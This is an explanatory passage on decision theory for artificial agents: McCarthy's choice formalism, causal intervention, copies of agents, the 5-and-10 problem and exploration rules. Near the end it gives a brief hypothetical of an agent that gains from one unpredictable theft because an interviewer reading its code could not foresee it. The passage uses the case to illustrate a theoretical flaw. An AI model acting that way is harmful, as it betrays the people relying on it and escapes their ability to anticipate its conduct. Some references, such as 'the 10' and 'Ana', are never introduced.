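Another formula states that the actor does whatever Choose picks. In McCarthy's example, John can do A₁, which would leave him with $2 million, or A₂, which would leave him with $1 million. He prefers more money, so it follows that he does A₁.

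John could derive before acting that he won't do A₂, and A₂ would still be worth $1 million to him. Result gives an outcome for every action, including those nobody performs, so not doing A₂ doesn't change what it would lead to. Similarly, a chess program works out the consequences of moves it will reject.

McCarthy thinks comparing consequences in this way is the most basic part of free will. On his account, a noughts-and-crosses program that compares possible moves has this part of free will, but one that makes exactly the same moves by looking them up in a table does not. His account doesn't require either program to be ignorant of its next move.

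But McCarthy gives the chooser the Result function in advance. Demski and Garrabrant argue that this solves most of the problem, because someone has already divided the world into an agent and everything else. An agent that has only the code of the whole world must find out for itself where its choice makes a difference.

One could instead represent the world as a network of causes, cut the agent's action off from its causes, and set the action to each option in turn. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* discusses this method, which also works if the agent already knows what it will do. Soares and Fallenstein object that the method treats the action as a single point in the network, whereas a real machine has many transistors and might overheat if it thinks too hard about one of the options.

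Soares and Fallenstein also object that the method ignores copies. Suppose two identical programs must each cooperate or defect, without communicating. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Changing one program's action while holding the other's fixed makes defecting look better, even though identical programs always do the same thing. Many decision theorists accept defecting as the right choice, but Soares and Fallenstein think it is wrong. An agent that searches for proofs can prove that it will get 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it cooperates. This ability to recognise copies is a large part of the reason for letting an agent prove theorems about itself.

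Two changes can keep the proofs but remove the harmful self-knowledge. Benson-Tilsen mentions proving what U would pay if another program, such as one that always takes the 10, ran in A's place. This gives the right payoffs, but Benson-Tilsen wants to study agents that can recognise copies of themselves by logical deduction. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* discusses leaving A's code out of the axioms, so that S cannot work out what A does and the spurious proof cannot begin. One participant objects that this again separates the agent from the rest of the world.

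Agents that learn from experience can try each action occasionally to learn its results. Demski and Garrabrant suggest having the agent switch to another action whenever it becomes too sure what it will do, which amounts to a chicken rule for probabilities. But an action may have different results when it comes as a surprise. Suppose an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. The agent might gain from a single unpredictable theft, because the interviewer couldn't foresee it. If the agent stole routinely, the interviewer would see that in the code and refuse to hire it.

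Alexander Kocurek argues that the problem of valuing logically impossible actions arises only under a fairly strong assumption, which is rarely true of people but may be true of artificial agents. Ana, for example, has no complete description of herself from which to deduce her answer to the firm.
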